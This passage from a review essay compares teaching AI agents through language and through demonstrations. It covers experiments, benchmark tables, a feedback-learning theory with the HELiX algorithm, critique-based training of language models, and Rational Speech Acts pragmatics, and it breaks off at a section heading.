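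Each colour in the game has a value between −6 and 6 and each shape a value between −3 and 3, and an object is worth the sum of the two. The teacher network is given these values and sends one signal to the student, which then has to pick the best of three objects. In the language condition, the signal is a string of up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of 80. In the demonstration condition, the signal is two examples, each showing three objects and the one the teacher chose. The tokens start with no meaning and gradually acquire meanings that earn rewards as the networks train together for 128,000 games.

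With three colours and three shapes, students taught by demonstration did better on assignments of values that the networks had not seen in training. With four or more of each, students taught with language did better. Their performance stayed fairly level as the game grew, while that of students taught by demonstration fell. The number of possible examples rises from 84 with three colours and shapes to 7,140 with six, but the number of colours and shapes to talk about only doubles, from 6 to 12. A statement such as "red is good" applies to many examples at once.

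Language also worked better than demonstrations when the teacher had little training. When the teacher had trained on only 5% of the possible assignments, students taught by demonstration chose no better than chance. Students taught with language still did well above chance, although the teacher used only two different messages in the run that Yu and colleagues examined. Those messages seemed to convey which colours and shapes were relatively good rather than their exact values.

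Demonstrations beat language in the easy game, but this result is less informative than it looks because the language networks may have had too few cases to develop a general code. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 ways to assign the values, and the networks did well on the ones they had trained on and worse on the rest. The comparison in the harder games was not quite even either, since two examples chosen from 7,140 allow about 25 million different signals, while ten tokens allow about 10¹⁹. But Yu and colleagues chose these lengths because neither method gained much from longer signals, and they found the same pattern with other lengths.

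### A growing vocabulary in a Minecraft world

Zhang and colleagues also cite Zheng and colleagues, who studied how a learner and a teacher can build up more abstract terms over time. The learner plays a two-dimensional version of Minecraft on a ten-by-ten grid. Its main task, baking pork, takes 68 actions on average and includes smaller tasks such as getting coal, which requires a stone pickaxe.

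At each step, the learner can either name the subtask it intends to do next, which the teacher confirms or corrects, or carry out its current intention and receive a numerical score. Every exchange has a small penalty: 0.01 if the teacher confirms a proposal, 0.05 if the teacher corrects it, and 0.2 for a score. The learner therefore benefits from proposing larger subtasks. If it already knows how to make a stone pickaxe, it can propose "make stone pickaxe" instead of proposing "get stone" and several other subtasks separately.

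The method beat ordinary imitation learning, in which the teacher corrects individual actions, by up to 50 percentage points in success rate for the same number of interactions. It beat hierarchical imitation learning, in which the learner also proposes subtasks, by up to 20 points. With one type of teacher, it needed just over 600,000 requests for feedback to reach a 70% success rate, while hierarchical imitation learning needed 1.5 million. With another type, after two million requests, almost 90% of the learner's proposals came from the most abstract of four levels.

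But the learner doesn't use natural language. "Bake pork" is the researchers' label for a position in a list, and the network receives a row of numbers that are all zero except for a one in that position. The inputs for "bake pork" and "bake beef" are as different as those for any other two tasks, and the network would learn just as well if the researchers called them task 14 and task 15. The teachers are programs, and they answer 600,000 questions, more than any person would. Zheng and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

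The 50-point gain is therefore evidence that naming subtasks helps, which is one thing language does. The 20-point gain measures the benefit of the new training method, including its incentive to communicate less. It is weak evidence about language because the hierarchical method also uses named subtasks.

None of these four studies involves a person teaching a machine. Sumers and colleagues' 2023 experiments are good evidence that people who share the relevant concepts can teach each other complicated rules better by telling than by showing. That finding is much narrower than Zhang and colleagues' general claim about observations. Showing conveyed simple rules almost as well as telling, and in the 2020 game showing worked better when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Sumers and colleagues also point out that people often teach music, dance, cooking and medical procedures by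 demonstration, even though these fields have large vocabularies. This matters for household robots because much of their work is more like cooking than like sorting coloured shapes.

### Language models as learners

Language models make it possible to teach a machine the same rule by showing or by telling. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 110 tasks on computers and 50 for a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has an arbitrary rule, such as which letter case to use in a notification or in what order to stack objects. The agent receives the goal and the rule, either as a written description or as a video of a person following it. Without the rule, agents succeeded at most 8% of the time, so they couldn't rely on common sense.

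| Model | Computer tasks, text | Computer tasks, video | Robot tasks, text | Robot tasks, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

On the computer tasks, the weaker models did better with text, but the two strongest did as well or slightly better with video. This is probably because the strongest models are better at working out the rule. They already have concepts such as letter case and alphabetical order, so a good example is enough to identify which one the person is using. The result is strong evidence that observations can convey abstract rules. However, Liu and colleagues designed the videos to reveal the rule, and the models still received the goal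 in words. An owner who merely lets the robot watch would give it less information.

A model may process text and video differently even when it gets the same score from both. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared which attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, matter most when Llama models identify a task from instructions and from examples. The top 20 heads for each method had only seven in common in one size of model and four in another.

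Language models also prefer simple explanations, as people do. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), several models learned invented numerical concepts from labelled examples and did worse as the concepts became more complex. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested GPT-4 on examples that fitted both a simple rule (copy the first digit) and a more complicated one (take the majority of three digits). GPT-4 followed the simple rule, but it followed the complicated one when the examples fitted only that rule. A teacher who knows about this bias can therefore correct for it by choosing examples that rule out the simpler explanation.

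Written rules are not always easy for a model to use, either. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) tested models on Kalamang, a language absent from their training data. A grammar book for Kalamang contains explanations in English and example sentences with translations. Adding the explanations to the translated sentences raised the score for translating into Kalamang by 0.7 points and lowered the score for translating into English by 0.3, but neither change was significant. Removing the translated sentences lowered scores by up to 8 points. The models had surely read about verbs and suffixes before, so knowing the terms was not enough to apply the rules. Newer models may be better at this.

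### How many demonstrations a description is worth

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Bruce Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measure the value of a description by how many extra demonstrations a learner would need in its place to make equally good predictions.

In one example, the learner has to predict an output that is the sum of five inputs, each multiplied by a hidden weight. A demonstration is one set of inputs with its slightly noisy output. A description states the weights approximately, say to within about 0.1 each. If the description is certain to be about the right task, it is worth about 106 demonstrations to a learner that has seen none.

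If there is a one in ten chance that the description is about another task, perhaps because the owner forgot to update it, its value drops to that of fewer than five demonstrations, and making it more precise hardly helps. The average squared error is 50 without any information, 0.05 with the reliable description and about 9.5 with the doubtful one. Nearly all of the 9.5 comes from the possibility that the description is irrelevant, which adding detail can't rule out.

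A learner can check a doubtful description against demonstrations. After 100 demonstrations, the description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations. This is a reason to combine the two, at least for an ideal learner. The language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested made far too little use of very precise descriptions when they answered immediately, but most came close to the ideal when they could reason first.

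Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, found a similar pattern when Claude Sonnet 4 edited slides in 85 tasks. When the request was vague, such as "make this slide look more professional", the model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks without a demonstration. A demonstration given as a plain list of recorded clicks and keystrokes raised this to 86.0%, which was not a significant improvement. Grouping the same steps under names such as "Open text box tool" raised it to 90.7%, a significant improvement over no demonstration. When the request was precise, success stayed between 85.7% and 88.1% with or without a demonstration. So the demonstrations helped only when the request left something open. They may have helped more when they contained some words themselves, but the evidence for this is thin, because grouping the steps gained only two tasks out of 43 over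 the plain list.

### People teaching language models

In a few studies, ordinary people did the teaching. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. They had 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and describing the unwanted comments to GPT-4. The researchers tested each filter on 100 comments that its creator had already sorted.

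Descriptions gave the best F1 score, 0.14 higher than labelled examples and 0.11 higher than keyword rules. They scored higher because they caught more of the unwanted comments, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Descriptions also worked fastest, reaching 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average. After that, people found it hard to improve their descriptions, and several began pasting examples into them. Participants as a group did not clearly prefer any method.

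This experiment is closer to the situation Zhang and colleagues describe than anything they cite, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language. The labels trained a small classifier that started with little information about what people find offensive, whereas the descriptions went to GPT-4, which could already recognize insults, so part of the advantage came from GPT-4 being the better learner.

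In the user study for *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), people steered a language model either by repeatedly rewriting their own prompts or by supplying a few examples of the output they wanted. The model's answers won 46.9% of comparisons when it used the rewritten prompts and 51.6% when its prompt contained the examples. Training the model on the examples raised the win rate to 68.8%, but this changed how the model learned as well as how people taught it.

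*ALLOY* (2025) tested a browser extension that turns a recorded demonstration into a reusable procedure for a web agent. The 12 participants were satisfied with the first attempt in 9 of 12 cases when they gave a demonstration and in 7 of 12 when they wrote a prompt. Demonstrations did better overall only because of the easiest task, posting on social media, where they succeeded in 4 of 4 cases and prompts in 1 of 4. On the other two tasks, prompts did slightly better. With so few people, neither difference means much. The more useful finding is that all 12 participants could then adapt their recorded procedure to a similar task, such as planning a trip to a different city, with a written instruction in at most two attempts. Sumers and colleagues had suggested much the same order in 2020, with demonstrations first to show the general behaviour and words afterwards to correct the details.

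## How much a piece of feedback can tell the learner

The learner received the descriptions in the last section before it had done anything, but people also comment on what an agent has just done. Some of these comments are far more informative than others. A tea-making robot told "You added the milk before the water boiled" could need many fewer attempts than one told only "Wrong." In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of how much difference this makes.

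### Learning without seeing the reward

In this setting, the agent takes an action, receives text in reply and tries again. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the agent never sees the reward and has to work out from the text which actions earn the most. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always taking the best action.

The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing the task in enough detail to determine the reward and feedback for every action. After each piece of feedback, the agent discards the hypotheses that the feedback contradicts. This requires a *hypothesis verifier*, a function ℓ(a, o, η) that returns 0 if the feedback o on action a is consistent with hypothesis η, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't.

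The verifier checks which possibilities fit the feedback, not whether the action was good. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent guesses heads and hears "match", the verifier rules out 0. A plain "miss" would rule out nothing. But if the reply also says that the coin seems to favour tails, that counts against 0.5.

### The transfer eluder dimension

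If two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but predict different rewards for the next action, that action could still surprise the agent. The *transfer eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each one could still surprise the agent after all the earlier ones. When this dimension is small, the agent learns a lot about the rewards from each piece of feedback.

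Formally, an action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if, for every pair of hypotheses η and η′,

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

The average E is over the feedback o that the agent would receive if η′ were true, and ℓ_min is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could get from that feedback. The sum therefore measures how strongly the feedback would count against η if η′ were true. For a to depend on the earlier actions, the two hypotheses must predict nearly the same reward for a whenever this sum is small. Otherwise a is independent of them. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each action is independent of its predecessors, for some tolerance no smaller than ε.

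This adapts the older eluder dimension, which measures the same thing for learners that see their rewards.

### Five steps with ten options each

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to an agent that must find the one correct solution to a maths problem, which has L steps with n options for each. The agent earns 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. With five steps and ten options for each, this is like opening a combination lock with five dials.

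| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Order of difficulty | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Says only that it is wrong | n^L | 100,000 |
| Names the first wrong step | n × L | 50 |
| Corrects the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| Shows the whole solution | constant | 1 |

If a task has five steps with ten options each, an agent that is told only "wrong" can rule out just one of 100,000 combinations. It doesn't learn whether it got four steps right or none.

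If the teacher names the first wrong step, the agent can solve the problem one step at a time. If step 3 is the first mistake, for example, the agent learns that steps 1 and 2 are correct and can rule out one option for step 3. With five steps and at most nine wrong options for each, the agent fails at most 45 times, slightly below the theoretical bound of 10 × 5. If the teacher also gives the correct step, each failure settles at least one step, so the agent fails at most five times. If the teacher shows the whole solution, the agent only has to copy it.

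The improvement from 100,000 to 50 doesn't require language, since the teacher could convey the same information by holding up three fingers. The improvement depends on what the feedback contains, and the most informative kind in the table is a demonstration. The theory's definition of language feedback is also broad enough to include numerical rewards, preferences and demonstrations. The theory is therefore a strong argument for informative feedback, but it doesn't show that words can convey something that observations can't.

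The example makes demonstrations look more informative than they often are. Because there is only one correct solution and everything else earns nothing, seeing that solution reveals the reward for every action. A recording of someone carrying a mug around a laptop reveals much less about the rewards for other actions. Xu and colleagues point out that when feedback reveals the best action but not the other rewards, their measure can be infinite, even though the agent can copy that action. The measure therefore gives an upper limit on how hard a problem is, and they leave finding a lower limit as an open problem.

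More informative feedback demands more from the teacher. A teacher can mark an answer wrong by checking only the final result, but must know the whole solution to demonstrate it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, recommend critiques as a compromise because they tell the learner more than a score and require less from the teacher than a demonstration.

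### What a comparison can carry

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one solution among 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits. A pairwise preference has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. Any method therefore needs at least 17 comparisons to guarantee finding the solution.

A verdict of "right" or "wrong" can also carry at most one bit, but it usually carries much less. The agent's first guess at the five-step solution is almost certainly wrong, so the verdict on it carries only about 0.0002 bits on average. Comparing two attempts can tell the agent more if the person prefers the one that goes wrong later. If only complete solutions count, though, two wrong attempts are equally bad and comparing them reveals nothing.

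Comparisons can also omit information that a comment would supply. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted errors in good answers to difficult questions and asked language models to improve them, with or without a simulated user's comment about the error. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with the comment and 42.7% without it. A larger model fixed 95.6% with the comment and 86.3% without it.

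They then took the cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the error, and had a stronger model choose the better of the two revisions without seeing the comment. It chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of the small model's cases but only 54.6% of the larger model's. A user who had noticed the error would presumably choose better. But developers often use language models as judges, and training on their judgements could lose much of what the user had pointed out. Real complaints from recorded conversations also helped the models fix more problems, although on that data the automated check for whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human annotators.

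### What the theory assumes

Three assumptions have to hold for the theory to guarantee that the agent learns.

The true hypothesis must be among those the agent considers, and the agent must be able to work out what each hypothesis implies about rewards. If the true hypothesis is missing, the agent settles on whichever wrong one the feedback contradicts least. For example, if a robot never considers that its owner might care about electronics, it could become convinced that the owner cares about flat objects. If the agent misjudges the rewards slightly, it may lose a little reward at every step, and further feedback doesn't correct this.

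The agent must also be able to check text against its hypotheses. Feedback it can't interpret is no more useful than random text, for which the transfer eluder dimension is infinite.

Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis must fit the teacher's possible replies at least as well as any other hypothesis does, on average. Occasional slips are harmless because they average out. But if a teacher regularly blames step 3 for mistakes in step 2, the agent will conclude that its wrong second step was right and discard the true solution. More feedback like this will make it more certain. This is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy at home, since an owner who praises bad tea to be polite violates it.

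Xu and colleagues prove that the dimension for learning from feedback is never larger than the one for learning from rewards, if one further condition holds. Whenever two hypotheses disagree about a reward, the verifier must be able to detect the difference from the feedback. Feedback that was always "Nice try" would not meet this condition.

### HELiX

The theory leads to an algorithm called HELiX. After each reply, it keeps the hypotheses whose average penalty is close to the lowest. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward and acts as if it were true. Either the agent earns that reward, or the reply is evidence against the hypothesis.

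Total regret over T attempts grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4) × √d, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of distinct hypotheses. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension. The average regret per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Reducing d from 100,000 to 50 cuts √d from about 316 to about 7.

A language model can't list every hypothesis, so the practical version prompts it for three that fit the feedback so far, and for the best action under each. The model then scores each of these actions under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under every hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score. This version relies on the model to propose hypotheses that fit the feedback, with no separate program to verify them.

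Xu and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Battleship, where the agent has 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and on Minesweeper, where it has 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares. In both games, HELiX collected more reward than the same model proposing one hypothesis and one action at a time, but it used about four times as many tokens. The extra tokens don't fully explain the higher reward, since a version without the check for agreement used even more tokens and did worse than the full algorithm. In ten Battleship games that the researchers checked by hand, the true hypothesis was among the three at about 96% of the steps.

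These tests support HELiX as a way to explore, but they give little evidence about the value of language. Both agents received the same feedback, and most of it was hits, misses and a map of the board, which are observations written as text.

### Critiques against scores in language models

Experiments on training language models compare the two kinds of feedback more directly. The usual baseline is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If one of eight answers is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.125. Training then raises the probability of every word in the correct answer with a weight of 0.875, and lowers the probability of every word in the others with a weight of 0.125. If all eight are wrong, every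 weight is 0 and the scores don't change the model.

Researchers have added text to this process in several ways. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Critique-GRPO, in which the model revises failed answers after reading a critique, then trains on its first attempts and a selection of the revisions. In RLTF, Song and colleagues train a model to give the improved answer straight away, or to predict the critique.

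*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, a method that uses error messages from failed programs to train a model. The model rereads its program alongside the error message, and training shifts each word towards what the model would now write. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads records of its attempts and comments from the evaluation, then rewrites the prompt. The model itself is not trained.

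| Method | Learner | Task | GRPO with scores | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Eight reasoning tests | 42.7% | 47.1% |
| Critique-GRPO | Qwen3-8B | Eight reasoning tests | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| RLTF | Llama-3.1-8B | Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2–88.0% |
| RLTF | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 52.6% | 54.8–56.7% |
| SDPO | Qwen3-8B | Competitive programming | 41.2% | 48.8% |
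| GEPA | Qwen3-8B | Six varied tasks | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Text feedback helped in every row, usually by about 2 to 8 points. The gain was larger on the logic puzzles, but it depended on how the model learned from the critiques. When Song and colleagues only showed it the critiques between attempts during ordinary GRPO training, it scored 35.2% on the first attempt, no better than with scores alone.

Text also reduced the number of attempts needed. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs. GEPA used 3,936 attempts per task on average, against 24,000 for GRPO, but scored lower on one of the six tasks, a mathematics competition (32 against 38). GEPA used most of its attempts to score candidate prompts and decide which to keep, so it relied on numerical scores as well as text.

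The strongest evidence that the content of feedback matters comes from questions a model kept getting wrong. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed about 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave it different critiques of these failures and let it try again. It solved 7.05% of the questions when told only that its solution was incorrect, 6.88% when also given the correct final answer, and 55.37% when given a step-by-step critique.

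The improvement from Critique-GRPO training is harder to attribute to what the critiques say. With "incorrect" as the only critique, Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 44.6%, so almost half of the 4.4-point gain came without any explanation of the mistake. In a separate breakdown, adding critiques and one random revision per question gained 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving more weight to unfamiliar words in the revisions added 3.1. The last two steps depend on having revisions, so the critiques contribute more than the 0.6 points suggest.

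A critique can also carry knowledge from a stronger model. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques for Critique-GRPO, and the model that wrote the critiques for RLTF was almost 30 times the size of the learner. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with its own critiques, about the same as with GPT-4o's.

SDPO doesn't need a stronger model either, because its feedback comes from running the code. An error message, though worded like a statement, is also an automatic record of what happened, so it is hard to count SDPO's success as evidence that language works better than observations. Hübotter and colleagues also compared error messages with demonstrations, which were correct solutions the model had found in other attempts. Accuracy was 39.9% after training with the messages alone, 42.6% with the solutions alone, and 48.3% with both.

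How much a model gains from text feedback depends on how well the model understands it. SDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Larger models also fail to use all the feedback they get. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback from a model that knew the correct answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But even the best of the 2025 models tested remained 15 to 25% below what they could have scored on these problems by using all the feedback.

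## Inferring what a person wants from what they say

In the last section's theory, the learner discards whatever its feedback contradicts. That works well for an error message, but a listener can often learn more from a person's choice of words than from what their sentences strictly rule out. If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", her sentence is true even if she ate all of them, but most listeners infer that she didn't, because she could have said "all". This is *pragmatic inference*, working out what a speaker means by asking why they chose those words over others. An agent that can do this learns more from each sentence, provided it is right about how its owner chooses words.

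### The Rational Speech Acts model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman formalized this idea in 2012 as the Rational Speech Acts model. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) use the cookie example to explain the model, then adapt it to agents that learn rewards.

The model starts with a literal listener, who knows only what words mean:

P_L0(w | u) ∝ 𝓛(u, w)

Here u is the utterance and w is a possible state of the world. The function 𝓛 is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false, and ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. Next comes a speaker who anticipates this listener:

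P_S1(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w))

U is how useful the utterance is to the speaker, and β is how reliably the speaker picks the most useful one. In the standard version, the speaker wants to be informative, so U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker:

P_L1(w | u) ∝ P_S1(u | w) · P(w)

Suppose there were three cookies, and Alice is equally likely to have eaten one, two or three. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each number a probability of 1/3, and one who hears "all" is certain that she ate three. With β = 1, Alice chooses between the true options in proportion to these probabilities. If she ate all three, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" has a weight of 1/3, so she says "some" only a quarter of the time. If she ate one or two, she always says "some", because "all" would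 be false. When her friend Bob hears "some", he knows that she would say it with probability 1, 1 or 1/4 if she had eaten one, two or three cookies, respectively. He therefore lowers his probability that she ate all three from 33% to 11%. With β = 3, it falls below 2%.

### Instructions and descriptions

For an agent, the unknown state w can be a person's reward function. Sumers and colleagues' 2022 paper also changes the speaker's goal to maximizing the listener's reward, whatever the listener ends up believing.

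In one example, a guide advises tourists on picking mushrooms. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. A mushroom's reward is the sum of the two, so a spotted green one is worth +3 and a striped blue one −3. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. The tourist picks one mushroom from each patch, but only the guide knows the values.

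The guide can send one message. An instruction, such as "Take the spotted red mushroom", is a partial policy because it specifies what to do in only some situations. A literal tourist takes that mushroom whenever it is available and otherwise picks at random. A description, such as "Green is +2", gives the value of one feature. The tourist considers every reward function consistent with the description, averages over them, and usually picks the mushroom with the highest expected reward.

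Which message is better depends on the *horizon* H, the number of patches in which the tourist will use it, including the one that the guide can see now. The speaker's utility is

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the expected reward in the visible patch, and U_future is the average over all 84 possible patches. Suppose the visible patch contains a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2).

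The instruction "Take the spotted red mushroom" earns 1 in this patch. It also earns 1 in the third of all patches that contain that kind. In the other two thirds, the tourist picks at random among kinds worth −1/8 on average, so U_future is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1/8) = 0.25.

"Green is +2" doesn't help in this patch because no mushroom here is green, so the tourist picks at random and earns −0.67 on average. But 64 of the 84 patches contain a green mushroom. If the tourist always takes a green one when there is one, they earn an average of 2 in those patches and −1 in the other 20, which gives an average of 1.29 across all 84. The average drops to 1.28 if we allow for the tourist occasionally not taking a green one.

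| Message | This patch | Average later patch | Utility at H = 1 | Utility at H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 1.08 |

The instruction does better than "Green is +2" when the guide supervises every pick, but worse once the tourist will visit three or more patches. The description still does better over those visits if the guide chooses an instruction with later patches in mind. The best such instruction, "Take the spotted green mushroom", averages only 0.75 because two patches in three don't contain that kind. Instructions do become more useful as the number of options grows. Even when all nine kinds are present, an instruction can identify the best one, which a description of a single feature often can't.

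A robot's owner faces the same choice between giving an instruction and sharing information. "Put that cup on the top shelf" is enough while the owner is in the kitchen, but telling the robot which cups chip easily would be more useful if the owner is about to leave for a week.

### What people chose to say

Sumers and colleagues then asked people to act as the guide. The 99 participants who passed attention checks each advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from menus, which gave 2,772 utterances. Each tourist would visit the visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown ones. Of the participants, 93 used both instructions and descriptions. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting only the visible patch and descriptions to the rest, as the model predicts.

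The researchers gave these messages to several simulated listeners. The pragmatic listeners inferred the whole reward function by asking what a guide with each possible set of values would have said. They differed in what they assumed about the guide's horizon. One of them inferred it from the message, by adding up the possibilities:

L1(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S1(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

Here s is the visible patch. This listener treats the form of the message as evidence. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking about this patch, so the listener generalizes cautiously, while a description suggests that the guide meant it to apply more widely. The listener also learns from what the guide left out. After hearing "Green is +2", it infers that no texture is likely to be worth as much as +2 or as little as −2.

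The table shows the average reward in a later patch, where a listener with perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. The last column shows how much reward listeners lost over 25 picks in a second simulation, where they could also learn by trying mushrooms.

| How the listener treats the message | Reward in a later patch | Loss over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no message | – | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
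| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Pragmatic inference helped overall, but the gain came from instructions, not descriptions. The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.423 more per patch than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.067 less on the 1,569 descriptions.

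A literal listener who hears "Take the spotted red mushroom" can't use the instruction in a patch that has no such mushroom. A pragmatic listener infers that the guide preferred it to the striped red and solid blue ones, so spots are probably better than stripes and red is probably better than blue. This is close to inverse reinforcement learning, with the instruction in place of an observed choice. The listener would have learned much the same by watching the guide pick the mushroom. So the gain on instructions, the largest in the study, comes from treating a sentence as an observation, and it doesn't show that language conveys more than observations do.

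Menus also make the listener's job easier than it would be in conversation. In an earlier study, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 teachers could type whatever they liked to a learner who was collecting coloured shapes. Praise or criticism, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of the episodes, and descriptions in 34%. Remarks about what the learner should have done instead appeared in only 6%, probably because there were 124 possible routes and the best one was hard to put into words.

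Their program splits each message into a sentiment score and the features the message concerns. "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16 and concerns yellow. "Top left would have been better" scores +17 and concerns whatever objects were at the top left. "Good job" concerns whatever the learner has just collected. The program then uses linear regression to find the reward weights that best explain the scores. When people taught these programs live, a version with added pragmatic assumptions performed nearly as well as human learners.

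### When the model of the speaker is wrong

The pragmatic listener did badly with descriptions because real guides were more honest than the model predicted. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's rewards has a reason to exaggerate. In the patch above, a literal tourist who hears "Spotted is +1" picks the spotted mushroom about 91% of the time. The false message "Spotted is +2" raises this to over 99% and the expected reward from 0.77 to 0.99. In simulations in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), a speaker who maximized the listener's immediate rewards told the truth only 36% of the time.

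A listener who expects speakers to give false values when that helps the tourist can't assume a stated number is true. After hearing "Spotted is +1", it still considers +2 quite plausible. But the human guides almost always gave the true value, even when a false one would have earned the tourist more, so the listener lost exact information by doubting them.

A simple fix is to interpret instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally. Going by the published averages, a listener that did this would have earned about 0.97 per patch, compared with 0.94. A more principled fix is to model the speaker as caring to some degree about the truth. In later experiments, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, found that speakers care about both what the listener will believe and what the listener will do, and trade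 one off against the other when the two conflict. An agent would therefore have to estimate how much its owner rounds and exaggerates, which surely varies from person to person.

A loss of 0.067 is small, but a wrong model of the speaker can do more damage. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this problem when people give demonstrations instead of speaking. In its example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and sees a person take the pavement. If the grass were allowed, someone who is just walking would be equally likely to use either surface, while someone who is teaching would step on the grass to show that it's fine. Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. After seeing the person take the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is just walking puts the probability that the grass is forbidden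 at two thirds, while a robot that assumes the person is teaching is certain of it. If the person was only walking, that certainty is unjustified.

Milli and Dragan prove that taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating an ordinary person as a teacher, in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Call the ordinary person H₀ and the teacher H₁, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that respond best to each. The teacher adapts to the literal robot R₀, so the pair (H₁, R₀) does at least as well as (H₀, R₀). R₀ is the best response to the ordinary person, so (H₀, R₀) does at least as well as (H₀, R₁). Therefore (H₁, R₀) does at least as well as (H₀, R₁).

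With recorded human demonstrations, the literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. One reason was that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions more accurately did not help either, because a model can be better at predicting what people do and still be worse for inferring what they want.

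The same risk applies to sentences. Alice may have said "some" because she didn't count, and a robot's owner may give a curt instruction because the phone is ringing. The mushroom listener that inferred the horizon beat both listeners that assumed a particular horizon. It also slightly beat the one that knew the true horizon, because people didn't follow the theory exactly. Being unsure about the speaker therefore protects the listener, but only against the kinds of variation its designers included, which here were differences in horizon but not in honesty.

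### What "the JetBlue flight" reveals

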